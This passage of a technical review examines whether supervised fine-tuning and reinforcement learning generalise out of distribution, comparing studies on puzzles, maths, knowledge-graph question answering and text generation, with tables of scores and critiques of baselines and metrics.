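Chu and colleagues concluded that SFT memorises and RL generalises. If the outcome depends on conditions, SFT should do much better when its training data are as good as RL's.

#### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the card puzzle that Chu and colleagues had used and on Sokoban, a game of pushing boxes onto targets. The models learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". In the OOD tests, the prompt renamed the commands, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4. After ordinary SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the Sokoban puzzles with the original commands and none with the new ones.

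To find out why, Lin and colleagues changed the test so that the prompt gave the new commands but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. The model solved 93% of these puzzles. It could still play Sokoban but ignored the line of the prompt that defined the commands, because that line had never changed during training.

They then replaced the four commands with random words in every training example. Success with renamed commands rose from zero to between 84% and 92%, and success on the trick version fell to zero.

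Varied prompts didn't help with harder problems. This table shows success rates on the card puzzle for Qwen2.5-7B. In ordinary training, face cards count as 10.

| Training | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 23% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 71% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 90% | 86% | 26% |
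| SFT, both | 93% | 89% | 29% |
| RL | 80% | 80% | 22% |

The middle column covers the rule that Chu and colleagues tested. Varied prompts made almost no difference on this rule, although Lin and colleagues say that they effectively resolve the failures Chu's team reported. Nearly all the improvement came from worked reasoning, probably because the new card values also call for unfamiliar arithmetic.

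Lin and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to SFT for moving the model away from the base model, which should help if distance causes the damage. On Sokoban, a strong penalty raised Llama-3.1-8B's success with numbered commands from zero to 62%, but cut its success on the original puzzles from 92% to 77%. On the card puzzle, strong penalties mostly stopped the model from learning. Staying close to the base model can therefore help a model follow instructions, but it also limits what the model learns.

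#### The amount and source of the answers

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, pointed out another inequality between RL and SFT. In their RL set-up, the model wrote eight answers to each maths problem, while in SFT it usually had one answer per problem to copy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways and tested it on twelve sets of general reasoning questions.

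SFT trained on one correct answer per problem matched RL on maths but did worse on general reasoning. Hou and colleagues then gave SFT as many correct answers to each problem as RL had produced, about 39,000 in all, which removed most of the gap. Adding 98,000 wrong answers, to match the total number of answers RL had used, brought SFT level with RL.

Training on solutions with wrong answers surprisingly helps, and Hou and colleagues suggest this is because the solutions still contain correct intermediate steps. This also complicates the finding about NuminaMath, since these incorrect model-written solutions helped while human solutions with missing steps did harm. A correct final answer may matter less than whether the base model can learn from how the solution is written.

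Answers from the finished RL model worked better than those from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture of the two worked best. With the full number of answers, a 90/10 mixture beat RL. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was 50/50 and only tied with RL (42.6 against 42.5).

Hou and colleagues think more answers help because they include rarer ways of solving a problem. They had a model label the methods used in the training answers and found 138 methods. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and the fine-tuned models used those methods more often on new tasks. They also prove a version of this for a very simple network. Each question has K correct solutions, one common in the SFT data and the others rare, and each OOD question can be solved in only one of the K ways. For large K, the fine-tuned network is almost always right if the solution that works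 makes up at least 1/log K of the training answers for the question. If its share is 1/K or less, the network is right at most half the time.

The general reasoning scores may overstate RL's advantage. RL raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8, but three of the twelve tests account for about 8 of those 10 points. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 9.2 and the RL model 45.7, while the model trained with SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1. The questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10. The scoring program probably could not parse most of the SFT model's answers, and some of RL's apparent advantage may come from teaching the model to answer in a form the program could parse.

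#### What the comparisons leave unequal

In Ren and colleagues' own comparison, SFT beat RL on science by 63.3% to 51.2%. None of the three comparisons gave the two methods entirely equal conditions.

| | The same for SFT and RL | Still different |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Base models, games and tests | SFT's worked reasoning came from another model already trained with RL on the same games |
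| Hou and colleagues | Base model, problems and, in the last comparison, number of answers | SFT's best data came mostly from the finished RL model, and test scores decided the best mixture |
| Ren and colleagues | Base model, problems, number of updates and length limit | SFT had a 32-billion-parameter model's solutions to copy, and total computing effort differed |

In the first two, SFT could match RL only after somebody had run RL. They are good evidence that copying answers doesn't in itself prevent generalisation, but weaker evidence that a developer could skip RL and get the same result. Lin and colleagues also chose checkpoints by their average score over the tests, including the OOD ones. Their main results omit the untuned models, so readers can use them to rank the training methods but not to tell whether any method improved on the base model.

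### A case where RL fails completely

RL can also ruin OOD performance, given the right base model. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such a model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put a label, A or B, in front of each of a set of multiple-choice science questions, then used SFT to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, two ways of responding. As "Alice", it answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B. As "Bob", it does the reverse. After SFT, the model used each name about half the time.

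The next step was RL only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 40% to 63% when they were labelled A, but fell from 40% to zero when the same questions were labelled B. RL on questions labelled B had the opposite effect.

The mathematics explains why. Treat the model as a mixture of fixed ways of responding, each with a weight wᵢ, where

wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ)

and RL adjusts the numbers ηᵢ. If rᵢ is the average reward that response i earns on the training questions, and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture, then ηᵢ changes at the rate

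wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 0.5, and on questions labelled A, Alice earns 0.63 and Bob earns 0. The mixture averages 0.315, so Alice's η rises at a rate of about 0.16 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The gap keeps growing until the model is always Alice. The formula doesn't include how well either does on questions labelled B, so nothing in training prevents this collapse.

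Barzdukas and colleagues got the same pattern when they replaced the labels with two different datasets, one of reading comprehension and one of science. They present the work as proof that such failures are possible, and don't expect natural failures to look much like this one. The work does show that a base model's earlier training can determine how RL affects OOD scores. The choice of baseline also matters a lot, because the original Gemma scored 65.1%, and compared with that model, the whole procedure gained nothing even on questions labelled A.

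### Could the view be wrong?

No evidence can refute the claim that the outcome "depends on conditions" if its supporters name the conditions only after seeing the results. They can attribute a drop in out-of-distribution accuracy on DNA questions after longer training to a model that was too small or a dataset that was too narrow, and attribute a rise to the right conditions.

Experiments could disprove the narrower claims. Ren and colleagues' results imply that a strong base model trained on checked solutions with long reasoning will eventually score higher on other reasoning tests than it did before training, even if its scores dip first. They found this with different random seeds, with coding problems as the training data, and with several model families. Predicting the size of the gain for a new model and dataset before training would be a harder test. Ren and colleagues didn't try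 every combination of data, training length and model, so it isn't yet known how far better data would make up for a weaker model.

The view also needs to yield predictions that its rivals don't. In the table of training datasets, the five versions of Qwen3-14B rank in exactly the same order on maths as on coding and science (although maths is not strictly ID for the Countdown model). This also fits the view that OOD scores follow ID scores, if good data raise both. But the versions rank differently on following instructions, and on the DNA task OOD accuracy fell while ID accuracy was still rising. In those cases, a developer can learn something from the data and the training length that the ID score doesn't show.

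### Beyond mathematics and games

A program can check the answers to maths problems and puzzles, and a model can often reach them by trying possibilities and backtracking. A model can learn to search and check from puzzles such as Countdown, but completing a knowledge graph often requires knowing a fact that those puzzles don't contain, such as what metformin treats. Long reasoning seems more likely to help when the missing fact follows from several others.

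The DNA task is the closest of these experiments to a knowledge graph, because its questions come from KEGG, a database of molecular pathways. But the prompt includes a description of the pathway and the genes, so the model has to combine information more than recall it.

Lin and colleagues say that open-ended writing still needs testing. Ren and colleagues did include some open-ended requests and had another model score the responses. Qwen3-14B-Base scored 0.53 before training, 1.42 after training on solutions with long reasoning, and 2.11 after training on the same solutions without the long reasoning. The best data for science were not the best for writing, so a training recipe that works on maths needs testing again on prose.

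### What a result needs to come with

These experiments suggest that a before-and-after score is hard to interpret without the following details:

- **The base model:** the exact version, any earlier fine-tuning, and its score under the same prompt and length limit.
- **The training answers:** how many there are, who or what wrote them, whether anyone checked them, and whether they include reasoning.
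- **The training prompts:** whether the instructions vary or stay fixed.
- **The training length:** the number of examples, epochs and updates, the learning rate, and OOD scores at several checkpoints. A single score can't distinguish a dip from a lasting loss.
- **The choice of checkpoint:** which data the experimenter used to pick it.
- **Unusable answers:** the share that hit the length limit or that the scoring program couldn't read, before and after training.
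- **In comparisons of SFT and RL:** how many answers each method used, where they came from, and whether either began from an already fine-tuned model.

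## Knowledge graphs: relations and graphs not seen in training

A model fine-tuned to answer questions from a knowledge graph may have learned how to use graphs in general, or only how to use the relations in its training questions. The difference matters because training questions rarely cover a whole graph. Freebase, a general-purpose graph, has 6,265 relations in its best-checked part alone. A developer may also want to use the model on a graph with a different schema.

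### Two ways to get an answer from a graph

The answer to "Marie Curie was born in the capital of which country?" depends on two triples, (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw) and (Warsaw, capital of, Poland). Researchers call each step along a relation a hop, so this is a two-hop question.

In one approach, the model writes a formal query in a language such as SPARQL, and a database runs it. The model doesn't need the triples as input, but it must name the right relations exactly. In the other approach, a retriever finds triples or paths around "Marie Curie", and a language model extracts the answer from them. This requires no formal query, but the retriever may leave out a triple that the model needs.

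Both approaches depend on entity linking, which matches a name in the question to an entry in the graph. In *Beyond I.I.D*, Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2021) report that their system mistook "Mo", a religion, for the state of Missouri in the question "What is the belief of Mo?" They examined 100 questions that their best system got wrong and attributed 33 of the errors to entity linking. Some experimenters therefore supply the correct entities, so that the score reflects how well the system handles relations.

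One score is query match, the share of questions for which the model's query means the same as the reference query. Another is answer F1, which works like the F1 used for SQuAD but counts whole answers instead of words. A system that returns two of four right answers plus one wrong one gets 0.57. If a question asks where somebody was born, and they died in the same city, a query that uses "died in" instead of "born in" gets full F1 by luck but fails on query match.

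Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the system's first answer is right. A looser measure, Hit, counts a question as correct if any of the system's answers is right, and papers don't always distinguish the two. A system can score high on Hit by returning many answers. In *KGFR* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a system that returned ten candidate answers to every question scored 88.5 on Hit and 29.5 on F1. Adding a language model to choose among the candidates raised Hit only to 90.3 but F1 to 74.7.

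### GrailQA's three levels

Gu and colleagues built the GrailQA dataset to separate familiar relations from unfamiliar ones. A program generated queries from Freebase, graduate students wrote a question for each, and 6,685 online workers reworded the questions. The dataset has 64,331 questions, with test questions at three levels. In this table, S is the set of schema items (relations, classes and functions such as counting) that a question's query uses. The first example is invented.

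| Level | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Which shows did Bob Boyett produce? | Training covers all of S, and this form of query |
| New combination | Which theatres with room for at least 10,000 people have staged a show that Bob Boyett produced? | Training covers all of S, but not this form of query |
| Unseen item | What home games did the Oakland Raiders play? | Training lacks at least one item in S |

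The query for the theatre question is

(AND Theater (AND (GE capacity 10000) (JOIN staged_here (JOIN producer Bob_Boyett))))

The innermost part of the query finds everything Bob Boyett produced, the next part finds the places that staged those productions, and the rest keeps only theatres with a capacity of at least 10,000. A model could have seen "producer", "staged here" and "capacity" separately in training without ever having to combine them. Boyett doesn't affect the level, because the definitions ignore entities. The Raiders question needs a relation for the home team in a football game, and the training data contain no questions about American football.

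(Gu and colleagues call the unseen level "zero-shot". This has nothing to do with zero-shot prompting.)

Half of the 13,231 test questions are at the unseen level, from ten subject areas that the experimenters held out of training. They tested a generator, which writes the query piece by piece, and a ranker, which lists possible queries within two hops of the entities in the question and picks one. They ran each with BERT, whose representation of a word depends on the surrounding words, and with GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same representation in every context. The scores are F1 on the answers.

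| | Familiar | New combination | Unseen item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator, BERT | 53.9 | 36.0 | 29.3 |
| Generator, GloVe | 51.6 | 18.5 | 3.1 |
| Ranker, BERT | 67.0 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Ranker, GloVe | 67.3 | 47.8 | 33.8 |

The best system, the ranker with BERT, lost 13 points on new combinations and 11 on unseen items. The two generators were only about 2 points apart on familiar questions but 26 apart on unseen items, so the in-distribution (ID) score was a poor predictor of the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. This is a clear exception to the view that OOD scores follow ID scores.

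On the Raiders question, the generator with GloVe chose a relation for a team's stadium, which had appeared in its training data. With BERT, the generator chose the correct relation, probably because BERT had learned enough about football and language in pre-training to connect the question with a relation name that was absent from the fine-tuning data. The system learned to write queries during fine-tuning, so, as with BERT classifiers, there is no useful score from before fine-tuning to compare with.

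### Where the levels stand now

Later systems score much higher. *Distribution Shifts Are Bottlenecks* (Shu and Yu, 2023) compared its own results with published ones on the same test set. TIARA and Pangu help a language model find or choose the right query, and T5-3B is a larger version of T5 than T5-base.

| | Familiar | New combination | Unseen item |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIARA, fine-tuned T5-base | 90.6 | 76.5 | 73.9 |
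| TIARA, fine-tuned T5-3B, extra synthetic questions | 91.2 | 80.0 | 77.8 |
| Pangu, fine-tuned T5-3B | 88.8 | 81.5 | 78.5 |
| Pangu, prompted Codex | 73.7 | 64.9 | 61.1 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples in the prompt | 85.3 | 66.3 | 67.2 |

Familiar questions are close to solved, but unseen items still cost the fine-tuned systems between 10 and 17 points.

The two Pangu rows come closest here to testing fine-tuning itself. Both use the same method, but one fine-tunes T5 and the other prompts Codex with a few examples. The fine-tuned model scores 17 points higher on unseen items, which suggests that training on GrailQA taught it something that carries over to relations outside GrailQA's training set. But T5 and Codex are different models, and an untuned T5 would not be expected to match Codex from a few examples, so the 17 points don't measure how much fine-tuning improved T5.

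Scores could also drop between levels because the questions themselves are harder. Cui and colleagues provide a rough check by reporting scores on 1,000 GrailQA questions for their own system and for ToG and PoG, which prompt a language model without changing its weights. None of the three was trained on GrailQA.

| | Familiar | New combination | Unseen item |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToG | 70.1 | 56.1 | 72.7 |
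| PoG | 76.3 | 62.1 | 81.7 |
| KGFR with a language model | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.4 |

Only the pattern across each row can be compared with the earlier tables, because the samples and set-ups differ. These three systems were not trained on GrailQA, so "familiar" and "unseen" describe other systems' training data. They scored slightly higher on the "unseen" questions than on the "familiar" ones, which suggests that the drop on unseen items in systems trained on GrailQA probably does come from unfamiliar relations. All three scored lowest on new combinations, so some of the trained systems' drop at that level is due to the questions being harder in general.

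Keeping the language model fixed doesn't protect a system from new relations if its other parts depend on the training set. GPT-3.5's weights also stayed fixed, but it lost 18 points on unseen items. Its prompt contained examples from GrailQA's training set, along with material chosen by retrievers fine-tuned on that set. When the relations were new, the examples were less relevant and the retrievers hadn't been fine-tuned on those relations.

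### Changes in wording and in the kind of data

Shu and Yu divide the difficulties into shifts in schema, in wording and in "modality", meaning that a model pre-trained on prose has to work with structured data.

They tried to reduce the schema shift by generating more training questions. A program samples queries from across the graph, and a model trained on existing datasets turns them into questions. This raised TIARA's score on unseen items by 2.5 points with T5-base. Because the program can sample from any subject area, the generated questions may include some of the relations tested as "unseen", so part of the gain could come from TIARA having trained on those relations.

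One measure of sensitivity to wording is the standard deviation of F1 within a group of questions that ask for the same thing in different words, averaged over all groups. If a model gets three of four paraphrases right, the group's standard deviation is 0.43. If it scores the same on all four, the standard deviation is 0. On GrailQA's validation set, TIARA with T5-base averaged 0.017 for familiar queries, 0.203 for new combinations and 0.181 for unseen items.

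Group sizes probably explain part of why wording appears to matter ten times as much when the query is unfamiliar. The overall average was 0.066, which implies that about 70% of the groups were at the familiar level, although only a quarter of the questions were. The familiar groups must therefore be much smaller, and a group with one question always has a standard deviation of 0.

A model can also score well on this measure by getting every paraphrase wrong. On GraphQuestions, an older dataset where nearly every test question uses a schema item absent from training, synthetic data raised TIARA's F1 from 41.2 to 49.5 and the standard deviation from 0.157 to 0.170. Shu and Yu suggest that the model may have become more sensitive to particular phrases. That is possible, but the standard deviation also rises when a model starts to get some paraphrases right where it used to get none. Reporting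 how often a model gets every paraphrase in a group right would avoid the problem.

The evidence about modality comes from GPT-3.5. It copied about 80% of its queries from its prompt, and these averaged 86.2 F1, while the queries it composed itself averaged 30.3. Shu and Yu conclude that the model uses graph data less well than natural language. The gap probably exaggerates this weakness, because the model could copy a correct query only when a retriever had already found one, and the questions for which a retriever can do that may well be easier.

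### Moving between datasets on one graph

Recent transfer tests mostly use two question sets, both built on Freebase. WebQSP has 4,737 questions from Google search logs, which need one or two hops. ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) has about 34,700, which need up to four. The two sets are fairly similar because CWQ's questions were made by automatically extending WebQSP's. A CWQ training question may be a longer version of a WebQSP test question, so anyone who trains on CWQ and tests on WebQSP should check for overlap.

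GrailQA also uses Freebase, but models trained on it do badly on WebQSP. Shu and Yu report an F1 of 29.8 for their largest version of TIARA, or 34.5 when it was given the correct entities. A version of Pangu fine-tuned on WebQSP scored 79.6. The questions differ because GrailQA's come from generated queries and WebQSP's from people typing into a search engine. WebQSP's questions are shorter, and their words are less like the names of the relations. Some of the loss also occurs because the query language that GrailQA uses can't express every WebQSP query.

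TIARA with T5-base beat Gu and colleagues' BERT ranker on GrailQA as a whole, 78.5 to 58.0, but the ranker did better on WebQSP, 43.0 to 33.5, with correct entities and no further training.

Gu and colleagues also measured how much training on GrailQA helps a model that is then fine-tuned on WebQSP. These are the ranker's F1 scores, again with correct entities.

| WebQSP training data | No GrailQA training | GrailQA training first |
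|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43 |
| 10% | 53 | 65 |
| All | 67 | 70 |

The zero in the top row is the score of a model that had not been trained to rank, so the 43-point gain doesn't measure what fine-tuning adds to a working base model. The middle row is more useful. After training on GrailQA, using a tenth of WebQSP's training data worked almost as well as using all of it.

#### WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions

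Results differ widely on how well retrievers trained on CWQ transfer to WebQSP. *Reasoning by Exploration* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GNN-RAG, which trains a graph neural network (a network that passes information along a graph's links) to pick out likely answers. Trained on WebQSP, it retrieved at least one right answer for 92.1% of WebQSP questions. Trained on CWQ, it did so for only 55.1%, and the share of all right answers that it retrieved fell from 85.4% to 31.7%. That was worse than a similarity search with no training.

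Cui and colleagues found almost no loss in the complete system's F1 score on the same pair of datasets. Their retriever, KGFR, is also a graph neural network, with 28 million parameters. The language model that works with it stays fixed.

| Language model | Test set | Retriever trained on the same set | Retriever trained on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-max | WebQSP | 74.7 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-max | CWQ | 61.6 | 57.6 |
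| GPT-4o-mini | WebQSP | 69.0 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | CWQ | 53.7 | 52.3 |

The loss was at most 4 points, and it was larger when the retriever had trained on WebQSP, which has a tenth as many training questions.

KGFR's design may explain why it transfers so much better. Its retriever works from a one-sentence description of each relation, written by another model. The only information it gets about an entity is whether the question mentions it, so it can't learn that, say, a particular film is often the answer. The language model can also request more evidence when the first results are poor, which may hide some of the retriever's mistakes. But Cui and colleagues found only a slight loss when they tested the retriever alone, so the language model doesn't fully explain the better transfer.

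These scores show that the retriever's training transfers between datasets, but not how much that training added, because the comparison doesn't include an untrained retriever with the same language model and graph.

### Training on three datasets and testing on the fourth

Training on several datasets should make it harder for a model to rely on patterns specific to one of them. Alekseev, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *The benefits of query-based KGQA systems for complex and temporal questions*, tried this with four datasets on Wikidata, a large graph that volunteers maintain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on three of the datasets to write SPARQL queries, then tested it on the fourth. For comparison, they trained another copy on the fourth dataset and gave GPT-4o a few worked examples. All three models used the same entity linker. The scores are answer F1.

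| Test set | Training examples in that set | Qwen trained on it | Qwen trained on the other three | GPT-4o with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-10 | 402 | 27.6 | 29.4 | 33.8 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 17,864 | 30.3 | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| RuBQ 2.0 | 1,920 | 43.2 | 22.5 | 38.3 |
| PAT-Questions | 4,795 | 38.9 | 12.5 | 17.7 |

Calderon and colleagues call the difference between the two Qwen columns the target drop, which doesn't depend on one dataset being harder than another. It ranges from a gain of about 2 points on QALD-10 to a loss of 26 on PAT-Questions, whose answers change over time. Alekseev and colleagues describe the results on QALD-10 and LC-QuAD 2.0 as close to those from training on each dataset individually. This is fair for QALD-10, though its own training set is tiny and the other three contain about 24,600 examples in total. But on LC-QuAD 2.0, the model lost almost a third of its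 score.

The loss seems to arise largely before the model writes the query. When Alekseev and colleagues supplied the correct entities and relations, they found a relatively small gap between training on the test dataset and training on the others. A model can apparently learn to assemble queries for new questions when given the right entities and relations, but it performs less well when it has to choose them from a list that includes wrong ones.

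GPT-4o beat the transferred Qwen on all four datasets, but on three of them it lost to the Qwen trained on that same dataset. A developer with no training questions for a new dataset would have done better to prompt the larger model. The experimenters didn't test Qwen before fine-tuning, so these figures don't show whether training on the other three datasets raised its OOD score, or by how much. An untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model might well have failed to write valid SPARQL, in which case even a score of 12.5 would be a gain.

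### Moving to a new graph

A new graph can have different relation names as well as different facts. Han and colleagues trained several systems on WebQSP and tested them on 1,000 two-hop questions from MetaQA, a set of questions about a graph of films. Every system in this table uses Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the figures are Hit and F1.

| | WebQSP | MetaQA |
|---|---|---|
| G-Retriever | 67.3 / 47.3 | 12.7 / 5.6 |
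| RoG | 74.0 / 55.8 | 10.8 / 6.0 |
| GNN-RAG | 81.5 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 13.9 |
| RoE | 85.6 / 70.6 | 74.2 / 57.1 |

RoG's failure is the easiest to explain. RoG fine-tunes a language model to write a path of relations, such as "film, then director", and then looks for that path in the graph. When Han and colleagues tested RoG's retriever alone on the film graph, it found nothing relevant for any question. The model had learned to write relation names from Freebase, but the film graph uses different names.

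RoE, their own system, lets the model explore the graph one step at a time. At each step, the prompt lists the links leading from the entities reached so far, and the model picks which to follow and reports any answers it has found. It can therefore use a relation not seen in training, provided it can interpret the relation's name. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 60% of the training questions, using paths that lead to correct answers, and continues with reinforcement learning (RL) on the rest. RL rewards correct answers and paths that exist in the graph, including ones missing from the reference paths.

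With an 8-billion-parameter Llama, RoE had a Hit score of 93.9 on MetaQA, compared with 52.3 for the next-best system. RoE scored lower on WebQSP, at 89.1. Training rarely prepares a model better for new data than for the data it was trained on, so the MetaQA questions are probably easy for any system that can explore the graph properly.

Han and colleagues did not test the untuned Llama-3.1-8B with a graph. Without one, it scored 59.0 on WebQSP, so RoE's 30-point advantage over it combines the effects of fine-tuning and seeing the graph. If the untuned model could already answer most of the film questions when given the same step-by-step lists, then fine-tuning contributed little to the score of 93.9. The transfer would then come from the lists, which any capable model could use.

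RoE did significantly worse on MetaQA and another unfamiliar graph when it was trained without the RL stage. Han and colleagues infer that SFT alone led the model to memorise patterns in WebQSP. However, the RL stage used the 40% of questions that SFT hadn't, so the full system also trained on more questions, which may explain part of the difference.

*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes KG-R1, a similar system that uses RL to train Qwen2.5-3B. The model has four operations, which let it list the relations leading into or out of an entity and follow a relation in either direction. It receives rewards for making valid requests, retrieving a correct answer and giving one. The operations work on any graph made of triples, so a system trained on Freebase can use Wikidata without other changes. The developers report that KG-R1 keeps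 its accuracy on unfamiliar graphs and transfers better than earlier systems.

This design makes the choice of control even more important. Earlier systems differ from KG-R1 in their models, prompts and access to the graph, so outperforming them doesn't show what the model learned from RL. Comparing Qwen2.5-3B before and after RL, with the same four operations and the same limit on requests, would show this.

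#### A case where the untuned model sees the whole graph

Cui and colleagues do include one test of this kind, on a different task. ExplaGraphs asks whether one argument supports or opposes another, and its graphs are small enough to fit in a prompt. Qwen-max got 92.1% right with the entire graph in its prompt. It got 94.3% when KGFR, trained only on CWQ, selected the evidence and a program turned the triples into sentences. Without KGFR, but still with the triples written as sentences, it got 93.3%.

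When the untuned model had full access to the graph, the trained retriever's advantage was about 1 point, which could be chance on a test of 2,766 questions. This shows how small a gain can become once both systems have the same information. The result may not apply to large graphs, where a model can't read everything and a good retriever can help much more.

### Replacing names with random identifiers

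A language model can also answer many of these questions from memory. Alekseev and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the RuBQ questions without access to Wikidata, and it scored 77.0, far above any of their systems that wrote queries. A model may therefore score well on an unfamiliar graph by recalling facts from its training data, even if it uses the graph poorly.

Replacing entity names with random identifiers can show whether a model uses the graph or answers from memory. The triple (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes) becomes (E41, treats, E87), and the question "What does metformin treat?" becomes "What does E41 treat?" Medical knowledge doesn't help with that question, so the model must find the triple. It can still use the meaning of "treats", since the relation keeps its name.

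Replacing the relation name as well, to give (E41, R5, E87), removes its meaning too. The question then has to be something like "What does R5 link E41 to?", and the model can use only the structure of the graph. A model that succeeds when only the entity names are replaced, but fails when the relation name is replaced too, depends on understanding relation names. That skill is useful, but it won't help on a graph whose relation names are opaque. For example, Wikidata's identifier for the relation "capital" is P36, and some systems may show the model only that code.

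The untuned model also needs to be tested on both versions, because random strings may confuse any language model. If its score falls as far as the fine-tuned model's, there is little reason to attribute the drop to fine-tuning.

PathQuestion, another dataset that Han and colleagues used, comes close to the second version because its graph is a part of Freebase with altered relation names. The retrievers of RoG and GNN-RAG had both been trained on questions about Freebase, but did poorly with the altered names. RoG's, trained on WebQSP's version of Freebase, again found nothing relevant for any question. GNN-RAG's retrieved a correct answer for 63.8% of the questions, but with so much other material that its precision was close to zero.

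KGFR's design includes some of the same precautions, since its retriever is not given entity names. When Cui and colleagues gave KGFR raw relation names instead of written descriptions, F1 fell from 74.7 to 71.6 on WebQSP and hardly changed on CWQ. However, they tested this only on Freebase, where the names are mostly readable. Descriptions might matter much more on a graph that uses codes as relation names.

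### Extracting triples from text

Extraction is the reverse task, in which the model reads a passage and writes the triples it contains. It should turn "Metformin is the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes" into (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes). The main choice is whether to fine-tune a model on labelled passages or show an untuned one a few worked examples.

A new schema can make the fine-tuned model look worse than it is. Suppose a relation is named "medical condition treated" in its training data and "treats" in the new dataset. If the model outputs the old name, it scores zero even though it identified the right relation. The untuned model's prompt includes the new name in its in-context examples, but the fine-tuned model's prompt may contain only the passage. A fair comparison gives both models the list of permitted relations and the same examples, and also tests the fine-tuned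 model with its usual prompt.

Strict scoring makes small differences look larger, because it counts a triple as wrong if any of its three parts is wrong. If a model gets each part right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 51% of its triples are fully correct. Raising the accuracy for both entities to 90% brings this to 65%, even if accuracy on relations stays at 80%. Scoring entities and relations separately shows which of them improved.

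Most of the people, places and relations in general text will have appeared in a model's pre-training data, so examples in the prompt may be enough to show it the format. Biomedical text has more specialised names and more disagreement about where a name ends, such as whether the reference answer is "type 2 diabetes" or "type 2 diabetes mellitus". Fine-tuning can teach these conventions, but they may be specific to one dataset. In the Italian medical experiments by Ferrazzi and colleagues, which covered the entity half of this task, the fine-tuned models improved least on new entity types. Relations may follow the same pattern, which is a good reason to score familiar and unseen relation types separately, as GrailQA does for questions.

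## Text generation: whether free text suffers more than fixed answers

A question about a knowledge graph usually has one right answer or a short list of them, while a summary or a prose description of a set of triples can be worded in many ways. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered a model's scores on out-of-distribution (OOD) data when it had to write text, and mostly raised them when it had to pick a label. It is harder to tell whether the writing itself got worse, because the usual scores measure its similarity to a reference text in one particular style.

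### Scoring a text against a reference

Four scores are common:

- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the output and the reference share in the same order, even if other words come in between. The length of that series takes the place of the number of shared words in the F1 formula for SQuAD answers.
- BLEU measures how many of the output's single words and runs of two, three and four words also occur in the reference. It penalises outputs that are too short, and usually runs from 0 to 100.
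- chrF compares runs of characters, so a word with the wrong ending still earns something. This matters in languages such as Russian, where endings change a lot. A variant called chrF++ also counts words and word pairs.
- BERTScore uses a model such as BERT to represent each word in its context, pairs it with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. It can give credit for synonyms.

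One of PeerRead's inputs is about making better use of discourse information (how the parts of a text fit together) to work out who wrote a text. The reference summary is the paper's title, "Leveraging Discourse Information Effectively for Authorship Attribution". The two outputs below are invented.

| Output | Shared words, in order | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers have found better ways to use discourse information to work out who wrote a text | 2 | 0.17 |
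| Using Discourse Information for Authorship Attribution | 5 | 0.77 |

The first output has 16 words and the reference has 7, so precision is 2/16, recall is 2/7 and F1 is 0.17. It is a fair summary in the style of XSum's one-sentence news summaries, but it scores less than a quarter as much as the second. (On BLEU, both would score zero because neither shares a run of four words with the reference. This is one reason why researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test set.)

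Suppose a base model writes the second output after seeing a few titles in its prompt, and writes the first output after fine-tuning on XSum. Its ROUGE-L falls by 0.60, although it understood the abstract equally well both times. Fine-tuning on another collection of paper titles could produce an equally misleading gain.

In *DCU-NLG-PBN at the GEM’24 Data-to-Text Task*, Lorandi and Belz (2024) had Mistral 7B Instruct turn triples into English and compared the results with human-written references. The model scored 23.3 BLEU with only an instruction, 40.2 with well-chosen examples in the prompt, and 55.1 after fine-tuning with LoRA. More than half of the 32-point gain therefore required no training, only examples of the kind of text the dataset contains.

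The remaining difference also looked bigger on BLEU than on BERTScore. On the test set, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B scored 52.3 on BLEU against 40.1 for the prompted one, but their BERTScores were 0.956 and 0.949. BERTScores tend to bunch near the top of the scale, so a small difference can still matter, but one would expect this pattern if the two sets of texts differed more in wording than in meaning.

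### Llama-2 on new datasets

Yang and colleagues tested each of their fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B on two OOD datasets for the task it had learned.

| Task | Fine-tuned on | New datasets | Compared with untuned Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a summary | XSum | PeerRead, CNN/DailyMail | Worse |
| Writing a question for a given answer | SocialIQA | TweetQA, SciQ | Worse |
| Judging sentiment | Amazon reviews | SST-2, Yelp | About equal at best |
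| Detecting paraphrases | PAWS | QQP, STS-B | Better |
| Inference | MNLI | RTE, GPTNLI | Better |

The losses on written text remained however many worked examples the prompt contained. On CNN/DailyMail, TweetQA and SciQ, more training examples didn't help either.

The proposed explanation is the size of the output space, the range of answers a model could give. In sentiment analysis, the answers are the same two words on every dataset, so the model can apply what it learned to new reviews fairly easily. In summarization, the range of possible answers is enormous, and the right summaries for a new dataset may look nothing like those in the training data.

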